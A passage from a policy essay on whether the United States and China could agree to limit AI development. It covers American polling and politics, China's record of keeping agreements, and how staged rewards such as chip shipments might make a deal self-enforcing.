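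Congress could also make a deal harder by tightening chip controls, which would add to Beijing's suspicion that Washington will hold China back whatever agreement it signs. Wiblin expects majorities in both parties to support tighter controls, though he thinks the controls would strengthen Washington's negotiating position. GZERO Media says the Huang scandal has strengthened both the Democrats and the hawks in Trump's administration.

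Voters mostly favour caution. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He also reports that 67 percent think AI is advancing too fast and 2 percent think it is advancing too slowly. Support this broad would help an agreement survive a change of president. But Wiblin says AI was only the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the backlash in the election, so politicians who ignored it might lose little support. None of the poll questions he cites is about whether Americans would accept limits negotiated with China.

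In Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson says that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the country would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the obstacle is mostly psychological, because people treat China's ambitions as achievements and a few successes as typical. During a long pause, one impressive Chinese product could revive fears of losing the lead, even if China were keeping its promises. Regular public inspection reports would help the agreement's supporters answer those fears.

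Wiblin expects support for strict rules to grow sharply after another frightening accident. Legislators who knew little about AI would then write the rules quickly, while the public demanded something simple like a ban on superintelligence. An agreement made in those conditions could be strong at first but lose support as memories of the accident faded, unless Congress had given a permanent agency the money and staff to run it.

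### What binds Beijing

Xi doesn't face elections or term limits, and no independent court can make the Chinese government keep an agreement. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties, but the Communist Party controls it. China's leaders can therefore keep a policy for decades or abandon it quickly.

China has kept some of its promises and broken others. In September 2015 Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through hacking for commercial gain. Security researchers saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, though the decline had begun before the agreement, and by 2018 American officials accused China of breaking it. In January 2020 China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years. The economist Chad Bown calculated that it bought only 58 percent of the total it had committed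 to, though the pandemic was partly responsible. But China has not announced a nuclear test since it signed the test ban treaty in 1996. Stopping tests was a much smaller sacrifice for China than giving up AI would be, and other countries' monitoring stations would probably have detected a large explosion.

Chinese attitudes to AI risk suggest that Beijing might keep some promises more readily than others. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, argues in the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes the risks seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. An agreement that applied the same rules to both countries would fit this view better than one designed to keep America ahead. According to the podcast, a major security incident in China might make Beijing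 stricter about open models, but its handling of COVID-19 suggests that it would withhold information about the incident when other countries most needed it.

Chinese officials have equal reason to doubt that Washington would keep an agreement, since the United States has left both the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris Agreement. Neither government can rely on the other's law to guarantee compliance, so each would need to keep benefiting from the agreement. Barrett calls such an agreement self-enforcing. The Busan truce works roughly this way. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, notes that many of the truce's commitments are reversible and limited in time. China keeps exporting rare earths, the United States keeps tariffs down, and either can stop if the other does. The truce has so far survived new American chip rules and a spy scandal.

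An AI agreement could similarly reward China in stages, but Washington would have to choose the rewards carefully. If it released advanced training chips to inspected data centres every few months, China would have something to lose by cheating. By Gan's reasoning, however, each shipment would also shorten the time China needed for a breakout. Lower tariffs, access to American models, or chips that can only run existing models would avoid much of this problem.
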